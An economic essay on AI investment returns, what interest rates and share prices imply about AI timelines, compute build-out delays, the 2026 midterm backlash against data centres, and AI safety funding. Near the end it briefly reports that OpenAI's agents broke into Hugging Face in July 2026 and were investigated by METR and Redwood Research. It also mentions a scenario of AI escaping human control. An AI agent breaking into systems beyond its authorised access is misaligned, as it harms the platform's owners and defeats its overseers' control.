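The figure of 250 million jobs comes from an article published in September, *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* (Ivezic, 2026). Ivezic estimates that AI companies need $2.5 trillion of revenue a year to justify today's spending, and bases the calculation on jobs that pay $100,000 a year. Dividing the revenue by the salary gives 25 million jobs. The result rises to 250 million if AI companies receive only a tenth of the wages their products save, or $10,000 per job, and employers and their customers keep the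 rest. Ivezic says the answer could be 25 or 250 million depending on this share, but the news reports emphasised the larger number.

The $2.5 trillion is plausible if the boom continues. By the payback formula, an industry that spent $1.1 trillion a year on equipment lasting five years would eventually need about $2.5 trillion a year in revenue. Five companies alone may spend more than $800 billion in 2026. But the industry would need that much revenue only if it kept building at that pace. Collins puts the cost of AI infrastructure so far at $1.5 trillion, which by the same formula requires only about $675 billion a year.

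The step from revenue to jobs is weaker. AI companies also earn money from advertising, from consumers, and from tools that help people work faster. If 250 million workers kept their jobs and each used $10,000 worth of AI a year, the industry would have the same $2.5 trillion. Typical American companies planned to spend only $258–357 per employee in 2026, so reaching the target this way would also be hard. The comparison with American payrolls is also misleading, because AI companies sell to customers worldwide.

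The tenth is an assumption about revenue before costs, so it differs from Nordhaus's estimate of the profit that innovators keep. If it is roughly right, AI could replace 25 million jobs paying $100,000 each, equal to almost a sixth of American payroll employment, and bring its suppliers only $250 billion a year, a tenth of what Ivezic thinks they need.

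## What investment returns say about AI timelines

Poor returns on AI investment could be evidence that AI is less capable than its developers claim, in which case forecasters should expect longer AI timelines. Poor returns could also slow AI progress by leading investors to stop paying for chips and research.

Poor investment returns can be evidence that AI is weak, and they can slow its development, but either can be true without the other. If a price war wipes out developers' profits, the losses aren't evidence of weak AI, but they may leave developers without money for their next models. If customers find AI disappointing while Google keeps funding its research from advertising revenue, the poor returns are evidence of weak AI but do little to slow its development.

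### Interest rates and expected growth

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) looks for investors' expectations in interest rates instead of profits. It considers two extreme outcomes of transformative AI, one in which the world economy grows by more than 30% a year and one in which AI escapes human control and causes human extinction. People who expect either outcome should save less, because they expect to be much richer soon or not to live to spend their savings. When people save less, borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) to attract lenders.

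The standard formula is

r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. ρ measures impatience, including any risk of not being alive to spend the money, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. Economists usually set σ between 0.2 and 2.

With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect to consume 30% more next year will value an extra dollar less then than now, so they will lend $100 only if they get back about $131. If σ were 2, growth of 30% would still give a rate of 16%. A 10% yearly risk of extinction would raise ρ, and therefore the interest rate, by about 10 percentage points.

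Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using long-term forecasts from professional economists in up to 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average. At that ratio, a jump in growth from 1% to 30% would add about 15 points, which would be easy to notice. But expected growth explained only a few per cent of the changes in interest rates, so many other things affect them too. To support the link between survival and saving, they cite research from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

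Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in 2023. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that by 31 March 2026 the American 30-year real rate was 2.75%, its highest in 20 or 25 years but within the normal historical range. He thinks this rate rules out a confident market forecast of 30% growth any time soon, but that a forecast of 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates.

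The formula assumes that investors are certain about growth. Rates respond far less when faster growth is only a possibility. Suppose growth stays at 1% unless transformative AI arrives in exactly ten years, after which growth is 30%. With the same ρ and σ, the 30-year real rate depends on how likely investors think AI is to arrive then.

| Chance of 30% growth starting in ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
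|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 18.8% |

A 20% chance of transformative AI within ten years adds only 0.7 percentage points to the interest rate, because lenders still care about being repaid in the other 80% of cases. A rate of 2.75% is therefore strong evidence that investors are not sure of transformative AI within ten years, but it is hardly any evidence against their giving it a 20% chance, since government debt or monetary policy could easily move the rate by 0.7 points.

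### Objections and later tests

A reader of the 2023 argument objected that fund managers have no reason to price in the risk of human extinction. They earn money by picking investments that beat others, and no client pays them to work out whether that risk is 1% or 10%. This is a good objection to using interest rates to measure extinction risk, but a weaker one to using them to measure expected growth, because a trader who correctly expected rates to rise could make a lot of money and still be alive to use it.

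Chow and colleagues also list conditions under which fast growth would leave interest rates unchanged. If people care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, growth that raises everyone's consumption equally gives them no reason to save less. They also have no reason to save less if AI keeps producing new goods they badly want, because extra money then stays valuable however rich they become.

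Uncertainty lowers rates too, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. If growth is uncertain, the formula becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²),

where Var is the variance of growth. With σ = 1, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points takes only 2 points off the interest rate. To bring 31% back down to 2%, the standard deviation would have to be about 76 points, so ordinary uncertainty could not hide an expected growth explosion.

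A more serious objection is about who receives the growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI that automates most labour raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero. In the model, the rate falls because the gains go largely to people who own risky assets such as shares, while people who depend on wages may expect to become poorer, so they want safe savings and accept a low return on them.

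Maresca had earlier reached the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). In that paper's model, each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to build wealth beforehand. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. The direction of the effect therefore depends on assumptions about ownership that nobody can yet check.

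In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tested how interest rates on US government bonds reacted to 30 releases of major models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. To see whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. A result this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, and about 13% of the time over 30 days on either side.

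They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. After 17 of the releases, forecasters expected general AI sooner, and after 13 they expected it later. Interest rates fell mainly around the 17 releases that moved forecasts earlier. Good news about AI progress therefore lowered rates, although the simple formula predicts it should raise them.

Taken literally, the simple formula implies that each release made investors expect about 0.05 percentage points less growth a year, or think an extreme outcome less likely. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points, roughly half of normal American growth, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including Maresca's. One is that rich people save more of what they gain, so AI profits could increase the supply of savings. Another is that AI growth could make the US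 government more likely to repay its debts, but the price of insurance against an American default did not clearly change.

Daniel Björkegren extended an earlier study and found that rates fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open-weight ones. Ownership could explain this, since more of the gains from a closed model go to its developer's shareholders, while the gains from an open-weight model are spread more widely. The evidence is only suggestive because there were so few releases.

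Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, asked whether AI explains the rise of about one percentage point since 2020 in the US natural interest rate (the real rate to expect once temporary shocks have passed). They found that the rate fell by a total of 0.23–0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI releases. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and the rest is unexplained.

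These tests make interest rates a poor gauge of small changes in AI timelines, since nobody knows which way they should move. The tests do not refute Chow and colleagues' claim about extreme growth, because a new chatbot changes expectations far less than a credible forecast of 30% growth would. But 11% growth would also be extraordinary, and it barely affects interest rates in Maresca's model.

### Why share prices are a poor guide

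In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish warn against inferring timelines from the share prices of companies such as Alphabet or Nvidia. Extinction would make every share worthless, so a real fear of it would lower prices even if AI were advancing quickly. Shareholders might also gain little from transformative AI if a government seized the company that built it, or if the company had promised to give away most of its profits. The first company to build it might not be publicly traded.

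Chow and colleagues' last reason is that fast growth raises the interest rate that investors use to value future profits. The price of a share whose dividends grow forever is roughly D/(r − g), where D is the yearly dividend. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 1% gives r − g = 2% − 1% = 1%, and growth of 30% gives 31% − 30% = 1%. A dividend of $1 is worth $100 in both cases, so the share price would contain no information about growth. Faster growth raises share prices if σ is below one and lowers them if it is above one. Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below one.

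Share prices can also rise for reasons that have little to do with timelines. Andrews and Farboodi noted in an earlier version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), that AI firms could become very profitable by replacing workers at slightly lower cost, without much effect on economic growth. Around the 30 model releases, neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 moved in a consistent direction.

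Capital expenditure suggests much higher expectations than bond prices do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculates what five large technology firms must believe for their capital expenditure to make sense. The paper reports that this spending was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. In its model, AI productivity occasionally jumps, and one jump multiplies it by about 2.7. The firms could be wrong, as Britain's railway companies were about their revenue when they spent heavily in the 1840s.

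### Longer waits for larger data centres

Money also contributes directly to AI progress because it buys the chips developers need to train models and test ideas. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI predicted that growth in developers' computing power would slow even without a crash. Developers have to build in stages because nobody knows what the next stage will earn, and each stage takes longer than the one before.

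| Investment in compute by one developer | What takes the time | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

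Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch's model moves the date to about 2035. Growing from $15 billion to a trillion dollars takes less than two tenfold increases, so the extra year for each would explain only about two years of the five-year delay. The delay is longer because the waits accumulate as the developer grows.

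The length of the delay is uncertain. In one place Epoch gives eight months instead of a year for each tenfold step, and it considers four months plausible. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size usually takes one to two years. A developer can also use more of its existing compute for training, which Epoch thought could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

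Spending has not slowed since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. If compute spending started at $15 billion in 2025 and tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in 2029, a year before the date Epoch calculated without longer waits.

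But growth this fast can't last long. If it quadrupled every year, Anthropic's current rate of almost $40 billion a year would reach about $640 billion by late 2028, not far below the total Wachter and Wachter expected the five big firms to spend in 2026. Those firms' capex has grown by only about 50% a year. The developers can outgrow their suppliers for a while by taking a larger share of the available chips, but then they have to wait for new factories and power stations, as Epoch predicted. The recent figures show only that the slowdown has not started yet.

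### Algorithms and compute

How much a lack of money would delay AI depends on how much progress comes from compute and how much from better algorithms, the methods developers use to train models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who has data that outsiders lack as Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Kaplan says outsiders have usually overestimated these figures. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

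Anthropic said that most Claude models in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the most capable Claude models may have used more compute.

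A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $190–280 million, or 2–3% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. This estimate assumes chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 30% of full speed and rent for $2–3 an hour. The run would take about 93 million chip-hours. Most of Anthropic's spending must therefore go on other things, such as serving customers and running experiments. A developer that lost half its funding could still afford training runs of this size, but it would have to cut experiments or turn customers away.

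Progress in algorithms also depends on money, because less funding would mean fewer experiments. Nobody knows how much this would slow progress. A good idea may need only a small test, but some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and researchers can find this out only by paying for a large test.

### How long a crash would delay AI

A crash might delay AI only a little, for three reasons. The chips already in use would keep running under new owners. The largest technology companies have other businesses that can pay for research. And the total stock of equipment would keep growing even if capital spending fell. If the five big firms cut their spending from $800 billion to $400 billion a year, they would still spend about as much as they did in 2025, and each dollar would buy better chips.

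The biggest AI builders increasingly depend on borrowed money, and developers such as OpenAI still spend more than they earn, so they would have to shrink without outside funding. A funding shortage can last, as it did for British electrical companies after 1882. Because AI chips go out of date within a few years, a long shortage would eventually reduce the stock of useful chips.

A rough calculation helps compare these views. Epoch AI measures software progress by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same level of ability. By this measure, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) found that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to 30 times as much compute each year. Algorithms then provide slightly more than half of the progress, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

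If a crash stopped all growth in training compute for two years while algorithms kept improving at the same speed, AI would fall about 11 months behind. If the lack of experiments also halved the speed of algorithmic progress, the delay would be about 18 months. Kaplan's statement suggests that training compute has grown more slowly than these estimates assume and that algorithms matter more, which would make the first figure smaller. Halving capex would also cause a shorter delay than stopping compute growth entirely. A crash would therefore probably delay AI by months, and by more than two years only if the shortage of money lasted much longer.

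### When AI can do the work and when people use it

Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. He uses the term to mean, roughly, an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can.

The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before several of this year's strongest models came out.

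The gap of about twenty years comes partly from real disagreement and partly from the panel's far higher standard. An AI could match an ordinary person at most mental tasks and still do worse than a very good lawyer at legal work, and falling short in just one occupation would be enough to delay the panel's date.

Both forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. Wide use comes later, because firms have to buy the systems, reorganise around them and check the results. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected AI to cut their workforces only slightly over the next three years. That period includes Legg's date, but he and the executives could both be right.

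*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they differ on what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ on how fast AI will improve. Two people who expect AI to gain an ability at the same time can therefore expect its economic effects at very different times.

Interest rates, profits and productivity are mostly evidence about AI's economic effects rather than its abilities. A bond trader who shares Legg's timeline but expects firms to take twenty years to reorganise has no reason to demand a high interest rate on a ten-year loan. Benchmarks and trials of AI on real work are much better evidence of ability, and a company's accounts add little for someone who already has those results.

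### How far to move a forecast

An observation should change a forecast only if it is more likely, or less likely, when the forecast is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have a certain ability by 2032. If a share crash has a 40% chance of happening when AI is on course for that date and a 50% chance when it isn't, a crash should lower the forecast only to about 44%. The chance of a crash is probably similar in both cases, because railways, electricity and the internet all went through crashes while the technology kept improving.

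The table gives rough judgements for someone who did not expect the observation. Each row covers one observation alone, so the effect of a crash that also cuts capex is in the second row.

| Observation | Date AI has the ability | Date of wide use | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share crash | Later by 0–3 months | Almost no change | Prices also fall because of competition, higher interest rates or earlier overpricing. |
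| Falling capex | Later by a few months if spending halves, or by 1–1½ years if training compute stops growing for two years | Later if data centres are full, little change if many stand idle | Developers have less compute for training and experiments, but algorithms keep improving. |
| Rising layoffs | Almost no change | Earlier by up to a year if employers can name the work AI has taken over, otherwise no change | Employers also blame AI for cuts that have other causes, and recessions increase layoffs. |
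| Flat productivity | Almost no change | Later by a year or more if it lasts several years after most firms have adopted AI | Electric motors and computers worked for decades before productivity growth rose. |

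## Polls, elections and political backlash

People would probably demand different things depending on how many jobs are lost to AI and how much AI investments return. Workers displaced by AI want an income or another job. Investors who lose money on data centres want to know who misled them, and taxpayers want to avoid paying for a rescue.

| | Investors do well | Investors lose money |
|---|---|---|
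| **Many jobs lost** | Taxes on AI profits or on automation, and payments to displaced workers | The same help for workers with less profit to tax, plus rules for AI finance and no bailouts |
| **Few jobs lost** | Action on electricity bills, children's safety and the power of rich companies | Rules for AI finance, no bailouts, and perhaps less interest in regulating AI itself |

A backlash can also begin before workers lose jobs or investors lose money. Opposition to AI was already strong when Americans voted on 3 November 2026, although unemployment was low and the Nasdaq's 5.5% fall came two days later.

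### What people tell pollsters

In a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). In the United States, 71% expected fewer jobs, making Americans the third most pessimistic nationality (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026).

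Pew also asked Americans in June how AI would affect the availability of jobs over the next two decades. Among adults under 30, 73% expected fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024 (Cross, 2026, *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey*). For the first time, a majority of this age group (55%) was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. About half of all American adults feel the same way (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*), and only 9% are mainly excited.

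These questions are about jobs in general, so the answers do not show how many people fear losing their own. Nurses who feel their own jobs are quite safe can still expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs.

Pollsters using an ordinary poll would also struggle to separate people who fear losing a job to AI from people who have lost one. Based on American payroll data, AI has displaced no more than about 1.2% of jobs so far, which is at most about 12 people in a poll of 1,000 workers. Most of those 12 would be young people whom employers never hired, and they may not know whether AI was the reason. Almost everyone who tells Pew that AI will reduce jobs must therefore be reacting to something other than their own job loss.

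Pessimism has risen fastest among young adults, and young workers are the only age group with a clear employment gap in the payroll data. That fits with people responding to a worse job market. But Cross notes that young adults have only caught up with people aged 30–64, whose employment shows no comparable gap. News coverage and warnings from AI executives could explain pessimism in both groups.

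Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, met young union members in Michigan who had similar fears about the careers they were just starting (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said even skilled student programmers were anxious.

### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm calls AI a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

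Polls differed widely on how much AI and data centres mattered to voters. In October, only 3% of voters told NBC News that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked after the election what had driven people's votes, and AI came last at 1%, Mills reports. But 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026).

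Much of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. The October question allowed only one answer, while the exit poll let people count several issues as major. Someone who votes mainly on the cost of living could also call data centres a major factor in the exit poll, because data centres might raise electricity bills. The low figures are therefore better evidence about what decided votes, while the 56% better reflects how many people cared. Cygnal's respondents also placed AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies.

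Hashim's (2026) analysis for the publication Transformer, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

The results for individual candidates are inconclusive. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It argues that the issue no longer set Democrats apart because Republicans had turned against data centres too. Democrats may also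 have run these advertisements more often in races that were hard to win.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were "AI boosters" by its own scoring. This would be good evidence of a backlash only if boosters were clearly less common among the Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 out of 5 for support of data centres, against 1.97 for Democrats, so many of the winners probably scored highly too.

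### Votes against data centres

The local results were much clearer. On 3 November voters decided 41 local measures about data centres and took the restrictive side in 40, according to Bonatesta's (2026) *Voters favored limiting data center development*, published by Ballotpedia. They approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also rejected 13 measures that would have helped or supported development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. Communities that put data centres on the ballot were probably more hostile to them than average, but polls also show widespread opposition. In May, seven in ten Americans told Gallup that they opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

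Most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, though they still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to the exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that people objected to data centres' noise and their demand for land, water and electricity. Jobs came up indirectly in Cygnal's focus groups, where people described data centres as "soulless" buildings in which "nobody actually works". When the moderators explained that data centres run services such as satellite navigation and Netflix, some participants answered that those already worked fine.

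These complaints are about construction, so they follow builders' capital expenditure more closely than job losses or share prices. If a crash stopped construction, much of the local opposition would have nothing left to oppose, but people who feared for their jobs would still be worried. Local anger could outlast the crash if households were left paying for power lines built for data centres that never opened.

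Irwin, Hashim and Ford report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that the backlash also contributed to the fall in technology shares after the election. Hashim says Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data-centre capacity. A moratorium would hurt companies that have bought land and ordered chips for new sites, but could help the owners of existing data centres by making computing scarcer.

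### Proposals to protect workers

Politicians have clearer plans for data centres than for lost jobs. At a Newsweek event a week after the election, Mamo said he did not think there were robust policy answers for workers yet. He mentioned training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but said it would be hard to enforce such rules or to tell when automation had caused a job loss.

Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a "robot tax" similar to the automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas proposed. Sanders's tax was still a proposal at the end of 2026. The main difficulty is measuring how many of a person's tasks a new program has taken over, which a tax office would have to do.

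Efforts to make employers report AI-related layoffs have gone a little further. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who give notice of a mass layoff to state whether automation, including AI, was a reason. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs every quarter. A year later, Mamo still described such rules as only a possibility.

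Wage insurance pays people part of the difference, for a limited time, if they lose a job and have to take a worse-paid one. If a scheme covers half, someone whose salary falls from $60,000 to $44,000 receives $8,000 a year. The United States once ran a small version for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign competition, but stopped admitting new groups of workers in 2022. In April 2026 Tawil recommended designing and piloting wage insurance for workers displaced by AI, along with applied training and better data collection, because these would be useful whether displacement was fast or slow.

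Layoff reports and wage insurance start when somebody loses a job, so neither would cover young people whom firms never hire. An automation tax could cover them, since it applies even if a firm leaves a vacancy unfilled, but nobody has worked out how to collect it.

### Limits on data centres and on AI finance

Local limits on data centres were in force or forthcoming by the end of 2026, and governors may add to them. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many data centres, on platforms that included hard-line positions against such centres. Hashim thinks a national moratorium is possible but does not predict one. Mamo opposes a national ban because some areas want the investment.

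Voters in Perry, Ohio, passed a measure that requires developers of the largest data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. Of the local measures, it comes closest to financial oversight. It protects local taxpayers if a project fails, but not the shareholders and lenders who funded it.

There is less sign of action to protect investors. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) expects AI and data centres to feature prominently in congressional investigations, which it thinks will concentrate on the cost of living, national security, suspected corruption, and how the federal government uses its power and treats civil liberties. Committees could examine the borrowing behind data centres under one of these, but the list does not include losses on AI shares. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble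 bursts?* reports that the Bank of England has warned of a possible "sudden correction" in technology shares, but this warning does not limit borrowing.

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a backstop for the company's borrowing, then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI. That promise has not been written into law, and a later administration could decide otherwise, especially if an AI company's failure threatened banks or the military.

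The federal law that Hashim considers most likely would set tough AI safety standards, including mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He expects Congress to pass it in the first months of 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each house, or about 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks the election has made Trump more likely to sign, but says nothing about Trump is certain. The law would not address jobs or electricity bills, even though people's anger about them could help bring it about.

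### Both complaints at once in the 1930s

In the 1930s Americans blamed machines for unemployment and financiers for lost savings. The House Committee on Labor wrote in 1936 that labour-saving devices were "the chief cause of the growing number of unemployed", according to Morin. Congress had passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935, after Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed.

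The committee was probably wrong about the cause. Unemployment had been falling since 1933, and even among the concrete makers Morin studied, cheaper electricity eliminated fewer jobs than the Depression did. Voters and politicians can blame a technology for job losses that mostly have another cause, especially in a slump.

The two complaints led to different kinds of law. One specifically reformed utility finance, while the other helped workers regardless of why they had lost their jobs. President Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act, which created unemployment insurance, twelve days before he signed the holding company act. In 1933 the Senate had passed a bill for a thirty-hour week, to share the available work among more people, but it never became law.

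In the 1930s, anger at utility owners did not turn people against electricity, and the government built dams and lent money to bring power lines to farms. Voters in 2026 wanted fewer data centres, partly because they expected to pay for them through their bills and saw little benefit. The 1930s are therefore a better guide to how politicians respond to unemployment and financial losses than to how the public will feel about AI.

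### Whether a crash would strengthen or weaken the backlash

One argument is that people would be angriest if AI took jobs without producing visible gains. Workers might accept some disruption for cheaper services or better medicine, but so-so automation would give them neither. The 2026 campaign provides some evidence for this. Mamo thinks technology executives worsened the backlash by warning of mass job losses without explaining how ordinary people would benefit, and focus groups saw no need for more data centres.

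This argument depends on who fails to gain. Large profits for owners could make displaced workers angrier. Irwin and colleagues think AI touched on voters' sense that the government serves wealthy interests, and Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, compared the backlash to the decades of conflict that followed the Industrial Revolution. During part of that period, British owners gained while wages stagnated, so good returns on capital did not calm the conflict. Poor returns caused by a price war between AI developers might provoke less anger, since customers would get cheap services. Low prices and new jobs probably matter much more to displaced workers and their neighbours than whether Nvidia's shareholders make money.

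A crash could instead make regulation less likely, though there is little direct evidence for this. If it convinced the public that AI was hype, politicians would have less reason to regulate the technology, and some might want to rescue a struggling industry. The internet crash of 2000–02 did not persuade people that the internet was useless. Congress responded to the accounting scandals of those years with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened rules on company accounts, not on how people used the internet. The historian Margaret O'Mara, quoted by Transformer, cites the regulation that followed the Great Depression as one of the good things that can come out of a downturn.

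In these cases a crash led politicians to regulate finance, whether or not it changed their interest in the technology. After an AI crash, Congress might therefore spend its time on data-centre debt and accounting while bills on model testing or displaced workers waited. The share-price falls of autumn 2026 are too recent to test this, because the new Congress does not meet until January.

A crash would also leave the industry with less money to fight regulation. Leading the Future, a political network backed by venture capitalists and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in support when it launched in 2025. Much of its backers' wealth depends on the value of technology companies. The network lost its South Carolina race, which Hashim calls the only competitive one it entered, so its money had bought it little influence over voters even before shares fell.

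## How AI safety work is paid for and what poor returns would change

A crash could also leave less money for AI safety work, the research and testing meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. This work needs researchers, computing time and access to the strongest models, which only their developers can grant. It also needs evaluators who are independent of those developers, and government institutes with enough expertise to check what companies tell them.

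In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Philanthropy had paid for the investigators' expertise, although OpenAI provided the access. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, had awarded Redwood $36.6 million the previous November. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

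### Where the money comes from

AI companies employ safety researchers, but outsiders can't easily judge how much they spend on safety work. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, so a company can count the same project as safety or as product development. The sums could be large, since Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were running at almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 1% of that would be about $400 million.

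Spending on AI safety work depends on both revenue and share prices, because developers pay for it out of sales and money from investors. A company that sells shares before a crash still keeps the cash. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each when it went public in November (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company expects to keep about $117 billion from that sale and a private one alongside it. That would cover its computing bill for almost three years at the current rate, even with no revenue.

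Companies also support outside researchers, often with computing power instead of cash. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits of up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power it values at $250 million over five years, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). A joint industry fund of just over $10 million named no new recipients in 2026 and seems to be winding down.

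Philanthropy is easier to measure. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's estimates include some further grants for 2025 and also cover other funders. The table shows five of the largest funders.

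| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mostly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | More than a dozen donors, none of them big AI companies or their staff |
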